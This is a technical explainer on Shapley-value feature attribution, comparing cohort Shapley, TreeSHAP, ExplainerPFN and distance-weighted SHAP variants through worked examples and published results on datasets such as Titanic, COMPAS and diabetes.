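With identity rules or bins, each feature's attributions average to zero over all rows, so averaging them can't show which features matter most overall. In the children example, the third kind of person, C, has children but none at school, and C's attributions are (−0.634, 0.184). The positive and negative values across A, B and C cancel exactly.

The cancellation is general. For any coalition S, identity rules or bins divide the table into groups, and each row's v(S) is the average of its group. Averaging v(S) over all the rows therefore gives the overall average, whichever features are in S, so adding a feature changes v(S) by zero on average across the rows.

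Mase and colleagues solve this by squaring the distance from the overall average before applying the Shapley formula:

v²(S) = ( cohort average for S − overall average )²

Each row's squared attributions add up to the squared distance between its prediction and the average, provided that no row with a different prediction matches it on everything. Here are the results for the children example:

| Person | Share of the table | Ordinary attributions | Squared attributions |
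|---|---|---|---|
| A, child at school | 45% | (0.366, 0.184) | (0.235, 0.068) |
| B, no children | 45% | (−0.225, −0.225) | (0.101, 0.101) |
| C, children but none at school | 10% | (−0.634, 0.184) | (0.135, 0.068) |
| Average | | (0, 0) | (0.165, 0.083) |

The averages in the last column add up to 0.2475, which is the variance of the predictions. About two thirds of it goes to "has a child at school" and one third to "has children".

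These averages were already known from global sensitivity analysis, a field that studies which inputs drive the output of engineering and climate models. There, researchers call them Shapley effects. They use a value function that measures how much of the variance in the predictions a coalition explains:

v(S) = variance of E[ f(X) | X_S ]

On a table of rows, that variance is the average of the squared distances above. Because Shapley values are additive, each Shapley effect is the average of the squared cohort attributions. A row's squared cohort attribution for a feature therefore measures how much that row contributes to the feature's overall importance, and these attributions can also be averaged over a subgroup instead of the whole table.

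The squared values for a single row are harder to interpret. They can be negative when revealing the feature tends to bring the cohort average back towards the overall average. On the Titanic data, Mase and colleagues observed that features changed sign between the two versions for passengers with below-average predictions. A feature that raises such a passenger's prediction also brings it closer to the average. But the sign does not always change. C's prediction is below average, and "has children" is positive in both versions, because revealing it first moves the cohort average from 0.45 to 0.82, away from the overall average.

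For the Titanic model as a whole, sex had the largest effect, followed by class and fare. Squaring baseline Shapley in the same way gave more importance to sex and class and less to relatives aboard. Squaring marginal SHAP nearly doubled the importances. Most of that doubling occurs because this version compares each passenger with every other passenger instead of with the average, and the average squared difference between two random predictions is twice their variance, so only the relative sizes are worth comparing. On the Boston data, squared baseline Shapley put much more weight on "lower status" residents, rooms and crime rate than the cohort version did.

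### Exact and approximate computation

An exact calculation needs an average for each of the 2^d coalitions, and the Shapley formula then combines d × 2^(d−1) differences between them. The Titanic data have 64 coalitions and the Boston data 8,192. Mase and colleagues computed exact attributions for every row on a desktop computer:

| Method | Titanic, 1,045 rows | Boston housing, 506 rows |
|---|---|---|
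| Cohort Shapley | 6 seconds | 24 minutes |
| Baseline Shapley | 22 seconds | 2.6 hours |
| Marginal SHAP, all rows as background | 33 seconds | 5.8 hours |

Cohort Shapley was probably faster because it looks up stored predictions, whereas the other two must run the model on new inputs. Its computation still doubles with every extra feature. Hama and colleagues calculated the values exactly for 16 features, which required 65,536 coalitions and 524,288 differences for each target.

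A much faster exact method for every table is unlikely. Cohort Shapley with identity rules is the same as conditional SHAP on the empirical distribution, and Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that computing it exactly is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. The result holds even if the model only outputs one of its features. Any single cohort average takes just one pass through the table, so the difficulty comes from combining so many of them.

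The usual alternative is to sample orderings. The program shuffles the features, starts with the whole table and reveals the target's values one at a time. At each step it drops the rows that are not similar to the target on that feature and records how much the average over the remaining rows changes. Each ordering gives one contribution per feature, and averaging these over many orderings gives an unbiased estimate of the attributions. The accuracy depends on how much the contributions vary between orderings, not directly on the number of coalitions. Mase and colleagues note that sampling would work poorly if only a tiny fraction of the contributions were large enough to matter, but they think this is unlikely and had not seen it happen.

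The 1,024-feature molecule data may be such a case. Once only the target row is left in the cohort, revealing more features changes nothing, so a feature that comes late in an ordering contributes zero. Hama and colleagues scored attributions by how well they rank the features, measured by how the cohort average moves when features are revealed in that order. Using 500,000 samples took 75 seconds per molecule and gave a score of 0.149. Their own approximation took half a second and scored 0.318.

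That approximation, integrated gradient cohort Shapley (IGCS), removes dissimilar rows gradually. A parameter α increases from 0 to 1, and a row that differs from the target on k features has weight (1 − α)^k. All rows have full weight at α = 0, and only rows that match the target on every feature have any weight at α = 1. The weighted average therefore starts and ends at the same values as in cohort Shapley. At each value of α, a derivative gives each feature's contribution to the change in the average, and the program sums these contributions for each feature. The computation per step grows in proportion to the number of rows times the number of features.

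IGCS preserves the total, apart from small numerical errors, but can divide it differently from exact cohort Shapley. For A in the children example, IGCS gives about (0.338, 0.212) instead of (0.366, 0.184). Hama and colleagues show mathematically that the two methods' attributions should be close when there are many features relative to the logarithm of the number of rows. Their scores on the same kind of ranking test were already close on the 16-feature particle-collision data, at 9.7 for IGCS and 10.2 for exact cohort Shapley.

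### TreeSHAP as a comparison with observed rows

One widely used version of SHAP also avoids running the model on hybrids. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, a fast method for decision trees and models that combine many of them. Its "path-dependent" variant needs no background data. To compute v(S), it starts at the top of the tree. If a split tests a feature in S, it follows the target's branch. Otherwise, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) still describes the value function this way.

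Mase and colleagues interpret TreeSHAP as a kind of cohort Shapley. A leaf, the end point of a path through the tree, contains training rows that share a prediction. For each coalition S, TreeSHAP averages over all the leaves that the target could reach given its values on S. The cohort is then the union of those leaves, and the tree replaces the similarity rules.

The interpretation is helpful but only approximate. Van den Broeck and colleagues give an example with six rows and two yes/no features: (0,0) twice, (0,1) once, (1,0) once and (1,1) twice. The tree splits on feature 1 and then on feature 2. Three rows have feature 2 equal to 0, so a plain average over them gives (0,0) a weight of 2/3 and (1,0) a weight of 1/3. TreeSHAP gives each a weight of 1/2, because half of the six rows went each way at the first split. These weights don't reflect that rows with feature 2 equal to 0 are more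 likely to have feature 1 equal to 0. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) traces the approximation to an assumption that the probabilities factor along the tree's paths.

The rows in the leaves may not even resemble the target on S. Consider two trees for the children example. The first has a single split, on "has a child at school". The second splits on "has children" first, predicts 0 for everyone without children, and then separates the rest by whether they have a child at school. The trees make the same prediction for every real person and differ only at the impossible input (1,0). These are the values for A:

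| Coalition | Cohort Shapley, either tree | TreeSHAP, first tree | TreeSHAP, second tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| {2} | 0.818 | 0.45 | 0.818 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attributions | (0.366, 0.184) | (0.55, 0) | (0.141, 0.409) |

In the second tree, coalition {1} fixes "has a child at school", but the first split tests the other feature, so TreeSHAP follows both branches. One branch leads to the 45 people without children. TreeSHAP therefore compares A with people who have no child at school, even though the coalition fixes that feature at A's value, and most of the credit moves to "has children". Random forests often consider only a few randomly selected features at each split, so a forest could easily contain both kinds of tree.

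Two trees that agree on every possible input can still receive different attributions. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs an example in which the trees also have the same leaves. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) likewise concludes that path-dependent TreeSHAP depends on the tree's structure and not only on the function it computes.

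Mase and colleagues object mainly to how TreeSHAP determines which rows are similar. A tree's splits are chosen to fit the response, so similarity depends partly on the response and differs between the trees in a forest. TreeSHAP is fast and requires nothing from the user. But if a defendant claims that a risk score was unfair, the researchers want to be able to say whom the defendant was compared with. A short list of similarity rules gives an answer that a court could examine, and such an answer is much harder to extract from several hundred trees.

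## What is lost when only observed rows may be used?

Cohort Shapley can compare the target only with rows in the table, and often few rows resemble the target on several features at once. When a cohort is very small, its average depends mostly on the target's own prediction, so features that have nothing to do with that prediction can receive credit.

### How quickly cohorts shrink

Suppose a table has 10,000 rows and its features are independent, each with five equally common bins. About 2,000 rows share the target's bin on one feature, 400 on two, 80 on three, 16 on four and 3 on five. On six features, the expected number is 0.64, and about half of all targets match no other row. Getting 80 matches on six features would take 1.25 million rows.

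Real features are usually correlated. This gives typical targets more matches, because a row that matches on height will often match on weight too, but it leaves even fewer matches for unusual targets, such as someone very tall and very light. With 20 features like those above, usually only the target remains in the cohort after six or seven steps of an ordering.

Averages over small cohorts are noisy, and they are also biased towards the target's own prediction, because the target belongs to every one of its cohorts. Its prediction has about 1% of the weight in a cohort with 80 other rows, a quarter with three others, and all of it with none. Any feature that shrinks a small cohort therefore tends to move the average towards the target's prediction, even if the feature is pure noise. Leaving the target out would remove this bias, but some cohorts would then be empty.

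Mase and colleagues accept that averages over very few rows may be "poorly determined", but consider them much better determined than a model's output at extreme or impossible inputs. This is reasonable when the cohort has a handful of members, but less convincing when the target is the only member, because the average then includes no other row to compare it with.

### When every value is unique

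Sundararajan and Najmi point out what happens in the extreme case. Suppose that no other row shares any of the target's values, and that similarity means having exactly the same value. Revealing any single feature then leaves only the target, so v(S) = f(target) for every coalition except the empty one, and v(∅) is the average prediction. In each ordering, the first feature receives the whole difference and the others receive nothing. Each of the d features comes first in 1/d of the orderings, so every attribution is the same:

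φᵢ = ( f(target) − average prediction ) / d

Suppose a model predicts a flat's monthly rent as 20 euros per square metre and ignores everything else. The table also records the distance to the nearest station in metres and last year's electricity use in kilowatt-hours. The target flat has 92.5 square metres and a predicted rent of 1,850 euros, against an average of 1,250. If no other row shares any of its three values, all seven non-empty coalitions have the value 1,850. Each feature comes first in two of the six orderings, so floor area, distance and electricity use each receive 200 of the 600 euros. They would receive the same amounts if the model had reached 1,850 from electricity use alone.

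Even tiny measurement errors can produce this result. Sundararajan and Najmi used data on ten features of 442 diabetes patients, and a linear model that relied on only three of those features. They note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make all ten attributions identical, including those for body mass index, which has a large weight in the model, and sex, which has none.

### Two sources of error

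Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, treat this as one side of a general trade-off. They take conditional SHAP on the whole population as the correct answer and split a method's error into two parts:

error = (attribution from the available rows − attribution from unlimited rows) + (attribution from unlimited rows − correct attribution)

They call the first part observation bias, which comes from having too few rows. The second, structural bias, comes from the method's assumptions and would remain with any amount of data. Baseline Shapley has no observation bias because it uses a single fixed reference, but its structural bias can be large. Cohort Shapley with identity rules is the opposite case. Its averages would converge to the correct ones with unlimited data, but Zhao and colleagues describe this kind of estimate as usually "seriously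 over-informative" when data are sparse, meaning that it attributes information to features that have none.

One example has 100 rows and two independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is f = 10x₂. The target, the row being explained, is an outlier at (5, 1), with a prediction of 10 against an average of about 0. The model does not use feature 1, so that feature should receive no attribution. But only the target has a feature 1 value of 5, so revealing that value leaves no other rows to average over, and feature 1 receives 5 of the 10 points.

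Loosening the similarity rule does not help here. If values within 0.5 count as similar, about 24 rows resemble the target on feature 2, with an average prediction of about 9.2, but still none resembles it on feature 1. The attributions become roughly 5.4 for the irrelevant feature and 4.6 for the one the model uses.

The Bayesian bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by reweighting rows, does not reveal the problem either. Reweighting a one-row cohort leaves its average unchanged, so only the overall average varies. With identity rules, the irrelevant feature's attribution of 5 would have a standard error of only about 0.5. Users should therefore look at cohort sizes as well as standard errors.

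Zhao and colleagues also measured how much several methods' attributions depend on the number of rows. They compared attributions computed from 10 to 10,000 rows with those from the full training sets, using hourly bicycle rentals with 11 features and US census data on income. Marginal SHAP's attributions stabilized by 1,000 rows. Another method used a neural network trained to predict the model's output from a subset of the features. On the census data, its attributions at 10,000 rows were still much further from their final values than those of the other methods. The study did not test cohort averages directly.

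This network learns only from observed rows and their predictions. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* proves that the network with the lowest possible training error would reproduce the averages over exactly matching rows. A sufficiently flexible network therefore has the same sparsity problem, although limiting its flexibility can smooth the averages.

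Marginal SHAP's stability does not make it accurate by this standard. A classifier trained to recognise artificial rows classified 54% of marginal SHAP's hybrids as artificial for the bicycle data and 45% for the census data. Zhao and colleagues also gave the census model weekly working time twice, in hours and in minutes. Marginal SHAP gave credit only to the hours, while the trained network divided it unequally between the two.

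### Choosing the bins

Wider bins give larger cohorts, but they include rows that are less like the target. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the model simply outputs its value. The target's value is 97. With 10,000 rows and independent features, the number of bins has these effects:

| Bins per feature | Average prediction in the target's bin | Other rows matching on 3 features | Other rows matching on 6 features |
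|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 1,250 | 156 |
| 3 | 83.3 | 370 | 14 |
| 5 | 90 | 80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 95 | 10 | 0.01 |

With two bins, revealing the feature moves the cohort's average prediction from 50 to 75, although the target's prediction is 97. If other features then reduce the cohort to the target alone, they are credited with the remaining 22 points, even though the model doesn't use them. With ten bins the gap is only 2 points, but the cohorts run out of other rows much sooner.

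Mase and colleagues suggest a modest number of bins, based on results from related problems. Comparing the highest and lowest of three groups approximates a regression slope well. In survey sampling, using more than five groups brings little benefit, though a nonlinear relationship may need a few more. For propensity scores, which estimate a person's chance of receiving a treatment, the limit is about ten. But these results are for dividing one variable, while cohort Shapley combines the bins of many features, and ten bins on each of six features make a million combinations.

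Their own study of COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, had enough data to use only observed rows. They put prior arrests into five groups and age into three, and used two categories each for race, gender and the severity of the charge. This gives 120 combinations for 5,278 defendants, or about 44 people per combination on average.

Different reasonable bins can still give different explanations. For example, a dataset might have four equally common income bands, numbered 1 to 4, where the people in bands 3 and 4 own their homes and the others do not. The model's score is the band number, and the person being explained is a homeowner in band 4. One analyst keeps the four bands, and another merges them into two.

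| Coalition | v(S) with four bands | v(S) with two bands |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| {income} | 4 | 3.5 |
| {home ownership} | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| both | 4 | 3.5 |
| Attributions | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Income is twice as important as home ownership in the first analysis, but the two are equally important in the second. Neither rule is absurd, and a company auditing its own model could choose the one that suits it.

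Sundararajan and Najmi found this sensitivity in the diabetes data. They counted patients as similar on a feature if their values differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations, then repeated the calculation with 0.2. The attributions changed, including those for a blood measurement that the model did not use, and they concluded that it was "unclear how much smoothing to do". The cohorts must have been small, because only about 8% of rows fall within 0.1 standard deviations of a typical value of a normally distributed feature. That is about 35 of the 442 patients when matching on one feature and about three when matching on two independent features.

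Mase and colleagues admit that having to define similarity is a burden. They defend it by comparing it with alternatives such as training an autoencoder, a type of neural network, to model how the features depend on one another. The autoencoder also determines which rows count as similar, but in a way that is hard to inspect.

This is a good reason to make the choice explicit, but it does not justify any particular choice. A critic who can see the rules can at least change them and repeat the calculation. An analyst can do the same in advance and report only the conclusions that hold under several reasonable rules.

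### Missing, rare and mistaken rows

A table leaves out many people who could exist. Ten features with five bins each have almost 9.8 million combinations, and 10,000 rows can cover at most about 0.1% of them. Many of the missing combinations are impossible or very unlikely, but some will describe future applicants.

Suppose a loan model wrongly gives its highest risk score to anyone over 60 with less than a year of credit history. Recent immigrants could fit that description. If the table contains no such applicant, no explanation based on observed rows can reveal the fault, whereas a hybrid input might. The method protects against manipulation by ignoring unrecorded inputs, but this excludes possible inputs as well as impossible ones. *Threading the Needle* points out that a true conditional average would depend on the model's behaviour at unrecorded inputs.

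Mase and colleagues agree that possible but unobserved inputs could be useful, but they exclude them because it is hard to tell where a distribution ends.

Rare groups have few members in the table. A group that makes up 0.5% of 10,000 rows has 50. With five bins per feature, ten of them match the target on one further feature, two match on two further features, and fewer than one matches on three. For a group that makes up half the table, about 40 people still match on three further features. Attributions for someone in the small group are therefore much more likely to reflect the shrinking of the cohort than anything about the model. This is a serious weakness in fairness audits, which often focus on small groups. Following earlier work, the COMPAS study avoided the issue by excluding the 894 of 6,172 defendants who were neither Black nor White.

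Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of rare values by adding a column of pure noise to both their data sets. Its values were usually near 0, but one row in a thousand had a value near 10, or about 15 rows in the bicycle training data and 33 in the census data. The neural network trained on feature subsets produced large attributions for the noise when used to explain predictions for the rare rows, even though it was trained on the full training sets.

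Data errors also have more influence in small cohorts. An impossible row recorded by mistake makes up one eighty-first of a cohort with 80 other members, but a quarter of one with three others. An error in the target's own row can be worse. If a clerk types an age of 5 instead of 50, no other loan applicant resembles the target on age, so revealing age alone accounts for the entire difference from the average.

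### Many features

Hama and colleagues used IGCS, their faster approximation, to extend cohort Shapley to data with 1,024 features. This solves the computational problem, but the attributions still depend on the same observed rows.

The proof that IGCS stays close to exact cohort Shapley relies on sparsity. A row that differs from the target on m features remains in the cohort only if the coalition contains none of those features, which is true of a fraction 1/2^m of all coalitions. Suppose that each of 2,000 other rows differs from the target on at least 20 features. Then at most 2,000/2²⁰ of the coalitions, or about 0.2%, have any other row in their cohort. In the remaining 99.8%, the cohort contains only the target, so the value function is constant. The useful comparisons come from the few remaining small coalitions, which the Shapley formula weights much more heavily than their share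 of all coalitions.

The attributions can still be informative. The 1,024 features record whether fragments are present in a molecule, so most values are shared by many molecules and the equal-shares result does not apply. For one randomly chosen molecule, the model's prediction of how readily it dissolves in fat was 1.35 above average. Equal shares would have been about 0.0013 per feature, but the largest attribution was 0.029. The signs also made chemical sense. Across all 2,000 molecules, a common carbon chain received positive credit when present and negative credit when absent. In the molecules examined in detail, nitrogen lowered the prediction, as expected for a water-soluble component. This check is limited because Hama and colleagues examined only two molecules closely and each feature combined about 44 fragments.

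On particle-collision data with 16 features, they tested whether rarity alone could produce similar results. They computed Shapley values for how strongly each feature singles out the target, without using the predictions. When they revealed the features in order of importance, as in the ranking test described earlier, the ordering based on rarity scored 1.2, cohort Shapley scored 10.2 and a random ordering scored −0.5. When they hid the features instead, the scores were 3.1, 9.2 and 0.4, respectively. Rarity therefore accounts for some of the ranking in this data set, but not most of it.

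The cohort methods did much worse when the test changed the model's inputs. Hama and colleagues took pairs of similar collisions with very different predictions and replaced one collision's values with the other's, starting with the features ranked most important. Kernel SHAP scored 18.5, compared with 5.8 for cohort Shapley and 6.1 for IGCS. The researchers had expected this because the test uses hybrids and so favours methods that also use them. The result confirms that cohort attributions are a poor guide to what would happen if someone changed an input.

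### Learning from other tables

Another way to cope with limited data is to learn from many other tables what attributions usually look like. *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses a neural network trained to estimate attributions from a table of rows and predictions. Like cohort Shapley, this method never runs the model being explained, but the user does not need to define similarity between rows.

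ExplainerPFN is built on TabPFN, a model that learns from large numbers of artificial tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. For each training example, a table was generated from a random network of causes and effects, a small neural network was trained on it, and that neural network's SHAP values were computed. ExplainerPFN learned to estimate those values from the rows and predictions. A final step adjusts the estimates so that they add up to the difference between the target's prediction and the average prediction.

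Fonseca and Stoyanovich tested ExplainerPFN on 11 real data sets by comparing its estimates with exact SHAP values for a random forest. The correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. An ordinary TabPFN model given ten correct SHAP explanations from each data set did better than ExplainerPFN on seven of the 11, so even a few real explanations are probably worth using when they are available.

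In a further test on health insurance coverage in Alabama, with only four features, the correlation was 0.32. ExplainerPFN mostly got the direction of each feature's effect right but greatly overstated the importance of age. Fonseca and Stoyanovich report that it generally misjudges the size of attributions and becomes less accurate as features are added. It therefore does not yet help with wide tables, where cohorts are smallest.

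More training cannot remove all the error. The two models in the children example give every real person the same score but have very different marginal SHAP attributions. A method that uses only observed rows and their predictions must return the same attributions for both models. Fonseca and Stoyanovich recognise this, and aim for the attributions that are most plausible given the data rather than those of a specific model.

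If ExplainerPFN was trained to predict the usual marginal version of SHAP, its training targets depended partly on unrealistic inputs, even though it never creates such inputs for the table it explains. A low correlation with SHAP would then be hard to interpret, because some of the disagreement could come from errors in SHAP itself.

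## What happens when hypothetical inputs are weighted by their distance from real data?

Cohort Shapley runs out of data because only rows that resemble the target can enter an average. A method that keeps hybrid inputs can use every row for every coalition, but it has to limit the influence of unrealistic hybrids. One way is to take a weighted average. Each background row z acts as a donor, which supplies the values for the features outside the coalition S, and each resulting hybrid has a weight w(z):

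v(S) = Σ w(z) f(x_S, z_rest) / Σ w(z), summing over the background rows z

Equal weights give marginal SHAP. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps v(S) within the range of the model's outputs on the hybrids. (Joint Baseline Shapley multiplies by a density without this division.)

### Conditional SHAP as a weighted average

Conditional SHAP already has this form. Let u stand for the values of the absent features, those outside S. Marginal SHAP averages f(x_S, u) over the density p(u), while conditional SHAP averages it over p(u | x_S), which equals p(x_S, u) / p(x_S). Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, write the two value functions as integrals that differ only in this density. Multiplying and dividing by p(u) converts one into the other:

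E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ] = ∫ f(x_S, u) × [ p(x_S, u) / ( p(x_S) p(u) ) ] × p(u) du

The weight (the ratio in square brackets) is how often a combination occurs divided by how often it would occur if the coalition were independent of the other features. If they are independent, every weight is 1. An impossible combination has a weight of 0.

In the children example, feature 1 is "has a child at school", feature 2 is "has children", and target A is (1,1). For coalition {2}, 55% of donors produce the hybrid (0,1) and 45% produce (1,1). The combination (0,1) occurs in 10% of people but would occur in about 30% if the features were independent, so its weight is the ratio of the two, 0.33. For (1,1), the frequencies are 45% and about 25%, which gives a weight of 1.82. With the original model f = x₁, the weighted average is 0.45 × 1.82, or 0.82, which is the conditional value. Weighting by the density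 p(x_S, u) instead would give 0.79, because common donor values already appear often among the donors and this rule counts them twice.

Gnasso writes the conditional density similarly, using copulas, which describe how features depend on one another separately from how each is distributed. Gnasso's ratio uses the product of the absent features' individual densities, so it reweights the variant of SHAP that draws each absent feature independently.

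Nobody knows these densities for real data, so distance-based methods replace the ratio with a weight that is easier to compute.

### Donors that resemble the target on the known features

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, proposed what they call the empirical method. It gives more weight to donors whose values on S are close to the target's. For each coalition, the calculation has four steps:

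1. Measure the distance D between the target and every training row, using only the features in S.
2. Give each row the weight exp(−D² / 2σ²), where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
3. Keep the heaviest rows until they hold most of the total weight, for instance 90%, up to a limit such as 5,000 rows.
4. Run the model on the hybrids of the target and these rows, and take the weighted average.

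The distance is a scaled version of the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of the features' units and correlations:

D² = (x_S − z_S)ᵀ C_S⁻¹ (x_S − z_S) / |S|

Here C_S is the covariance matrix of the features in S. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations between the donor and the target. Suppose instead that S contains two features with a correlation of 0.9, such as height and weight. A donor who is one standard deviation above the target on both has a distance of 0.73. A donor who is one standard deviation taller but one standard deviation lighter has a distance of 3.16, because taller people usually weigh more.

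The method resembles cohort Shapley with gradual weights instead of a strict cutoff, but it runs the model on each hybrid rather than looking up the donor's own prediction. As σ shrinks, only donors that match the target on S keep any weight. Their hybrids are identical to the donors themselves, so the result is cohort Shapley with identity rules. As σ grows, the weights become equal and the result is marginal SHAP.

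Aas and colleagues describe the choice of σ as a trade-off between bias and variance. With a small σ, the estimate relies on a few close donors and has low bias but high variance, while a large σ gives higher bias and lower variance. They tried choosing σ with a corrected Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises following individual data points too closely. This is slow because each coalition and each target needs its own search. Sharing one σ among all coalitions of the same size gave similar results in less time. They also tested a fixed σ of 0.1.

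Close donors become scarce as S grows. Suppose 2,000 rows follow a multivariate normal distribution and the target lies at its centre, where rows are densest. A perfect match has a weight of 1. With σ = 0.1, the rows' weights add up to about 199 for one known feature, 39 for two, 10 for three, 3 for four and 1 for five.

Dividing by the total weight hides this scarcity. If the nearest donor is 1 standard deviation away and the next is 1.1 away, both weights are minuscule at σ = 0.1, but the nearest donor gets more than 99.99% of the weight after the division. The weights therefore indicate only how plausible each hybrid is relative to the others. In the earlier example from Zhao and colleagues, the model was 10x₂ and the target was an outlier on the irrelevant feature 1. If the target is not among the donors, v({1}) would be about ten times the feature 2 value of whichever donor is nearest.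 The empirical method therefore gives an almost random number in this case, whereas cohort Shapley was biased towards the target's own prediction.

For larger coalitions, Aas and colleagues therefore switch to a parametric method. One option is to assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. A standard formula then gives the distribution of the absent features, and the program draws samples from it. Another option is to use a Gaussian copula, where the program converts each feature to a normal scale, draws the samples there and converts them back. Their combined method uses weighted donors for coalitions of up to three features and parametric samples for the rest. In the journal version, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) say they chose this limit "based on experience".

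### How accurate is the empirical method?

The correct attributions are unknown for real data, so Aas and colleagues simulated data from known distributions. They used three or ten features and ran each experiment in ten batches, each with a new training set of 2,000 rows, a newly fitted model and 100 predictions to explain. They measured error as the average absolute difference between the estimated and true conditional SHAP values.

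With three features, the best method depended on the shape of the data. The normal assumption worked best when it was true, and the empirical method worked best when the data formed two separate clusters. The hardest test had ten features with skewed distributions and many extreme values, and a boosted-tree model:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP (Kernel SHAP) | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
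| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Multivariate normal | 0.377 |
| Empirical, σ = 0.1 | 0.307 |
| Empirical up to three features, then copula | 0.236 |
| Empirical up to three features, then normal | 0.199 |

The combined method reduced the error by 83% compared with marginal SHAP, even though the data were not normally distributed. This supports its use for estimating conditional SHAP. It is weaker evidence of how much unrealistic hybrids harm marginal SHAP, because the test also counts any real difference between the marginal and conditional quantities as an error. For example, with a linear model and three normally distributed features, marginal SHAP had the largest error once the correlation exceeded 0.05, even though unrealistic hybrids can't distort its attributions for such a model.

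Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions. Marginal SHAP and the combined method gave mostly similar results for features that were almost independent of the others, but very different results for correlated ones. In the combined method's explanation for one customer, one group of features raised the predicted risk more than any other group, while in marginal SHAP's explanation the same group lowered it the most. Aas and colleagues trust the combined method more because of the simulations, but the true values are unknown here.

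### Donors that resemble the target on the absent features

Neighbourhood SHAP uses the other half of the donor row. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, weight each donor by how close it is to the target on the features outside S:

v(S) = Σ d(z) f(x_S, z_rest) / Σ d(z), where d(z) = exp( −D(x_rest, z_rest)² / σ² )

D is usually the Euclidean distance after scaling the features. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues interpret the formula as importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution using draws from another. Here, the average is over a neighbourhood distribution around the target, whose density is proportional to d times the original density. Drawing from it directly would require an estimate of that density. Instead, the method draws ordinary background rows and gives more weight to rows that would appear more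 often in the neighbourhood distribution. Dividing by the total weight removes the need to know the neighbourhood density's normalising constant.

The two distances keep hybrids realistic in different ways. A hybrid differs from its donor only on S, and from the target only on the remaining features. Aas and colleagues give more weight to hybrids whose donor is similar to the target on S, and these hybrids are close to the donor. Neighbourhood SHAP measures similarity on the other features instead, so it favours hybrids close to the target. Donor and target are both real rows, and a small change to a real row often gives another realistic input.

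The choice of which features to compare also affects the total that the attributions explain. Aas and colleagues compare only the known features. The empty coalition has none, so all donors count equally and v(∅) is the average prediction. Neighbourhood SHAP compares every feature, so v(∅) is the average prediction near the target, and the attributions add up to the target's prediction minus this local average.

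### The impossible input again

The altered children model, which outputs −5 for the impossible input (1,0), illustrates the uses and limits of weighting. The table below explains the model's output for target A. For simplicity, each mismatch between donor and target multiplies the donor's weight by 0.1. One column counts mismatches on the known features, as Aas and colleagues do, and another counts mismatches on the absent features, as in Neighbourhood SHAP.

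| Coalition | Equal weights | Weighted on known features | Weighted on absent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| {1} | −1.70 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| {2} | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attributions | (−0.80, 1.35) | (0.13, 0.42) | (−0.16, 0.19) |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

For coalition {1}, the impossible hybrid has 45% of the weight in marginal SHAP, 9% when the weights are based on the known features, and 8% when they are based on the absent ones. Its output is so extreme that even an 8% weight affects the result, and having a child at school still lowers A's score according to Neighbourhood SHAP.

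A stricter weight helps only one of the two methods. If a mismatch on the known features has almost no weight, the attributions approach the conditional ones, (0.37, 0.18). At σ = 0.1, this happens with the kernel that Aas and colleagues use, because a mismatch on either feature is about two standard deviations and so has practically no weight. In Neighbourhood SHAP, reducing the weight per mismatch from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks the attributions to about (−0.017, 0.019). Feature 1 still has the wrong sign, and the relative sizes of the two attributions barely change, because the influence of the impossible input falls only as fast as that of every other comparison.

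Ghalebikesabi and colleagues expect small bandwidths to keep hybrids realistic if the data are "to some extent coherent". The yes/no features in this example don't meet that condition, because even the smallest possible change to A flips an entire feature, and one of the two possible flips produces an impossible person.

Neighbourhood SHAP can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. With the original model f = x₁ and the same weights, A's attributions are (0.07, −0.04). Revealing feature 2 removes it from the distance calculation, which changes the donors' weights and therefore the average. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that this does not violate the Shapley axioms. In their supplement, they also weight each donor by its distance on all features, so the weights are the same for every coalition. The result is a weighted average of baseline Shapley attributions, and an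 unused feature receives zero. In the example, this gives (0.03, 0) for the original model.

### Tests of Neighbourhood SHAP

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained classifiers on four data sets to distinguish real rows from the hybrids used in the calculation. The classifiers did much worse when the bandwidth was small, which suggests that hybrids near the target are harder to tell from real data. The researchers also repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues with the COMPAS data on reoffending, using a model that relied only on race when an input looked real and switched to an unrelated column when it looked artificial. For ten randomly chosen people, Neighbourhood SHAP with σ = 0.5 gave race a larger share of the credit than Kernel SHAP did, and the unrelated column had no effect.

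In another example, which used data on bicycle rentals, the target was an hour with a temperature of 0.82 on a scale where the median was 0.50. Marginal SHAP gave temperature positive credit, but Neighbourhood SHAP with a small bandwidth gave it negative credit. This may be because warm weather attracts cyclists only until it becomes too hot. Temperature and rentals have a correlation of +0.47 overall, but −0.08 among hours with temperatures within 0.05 of the target's.

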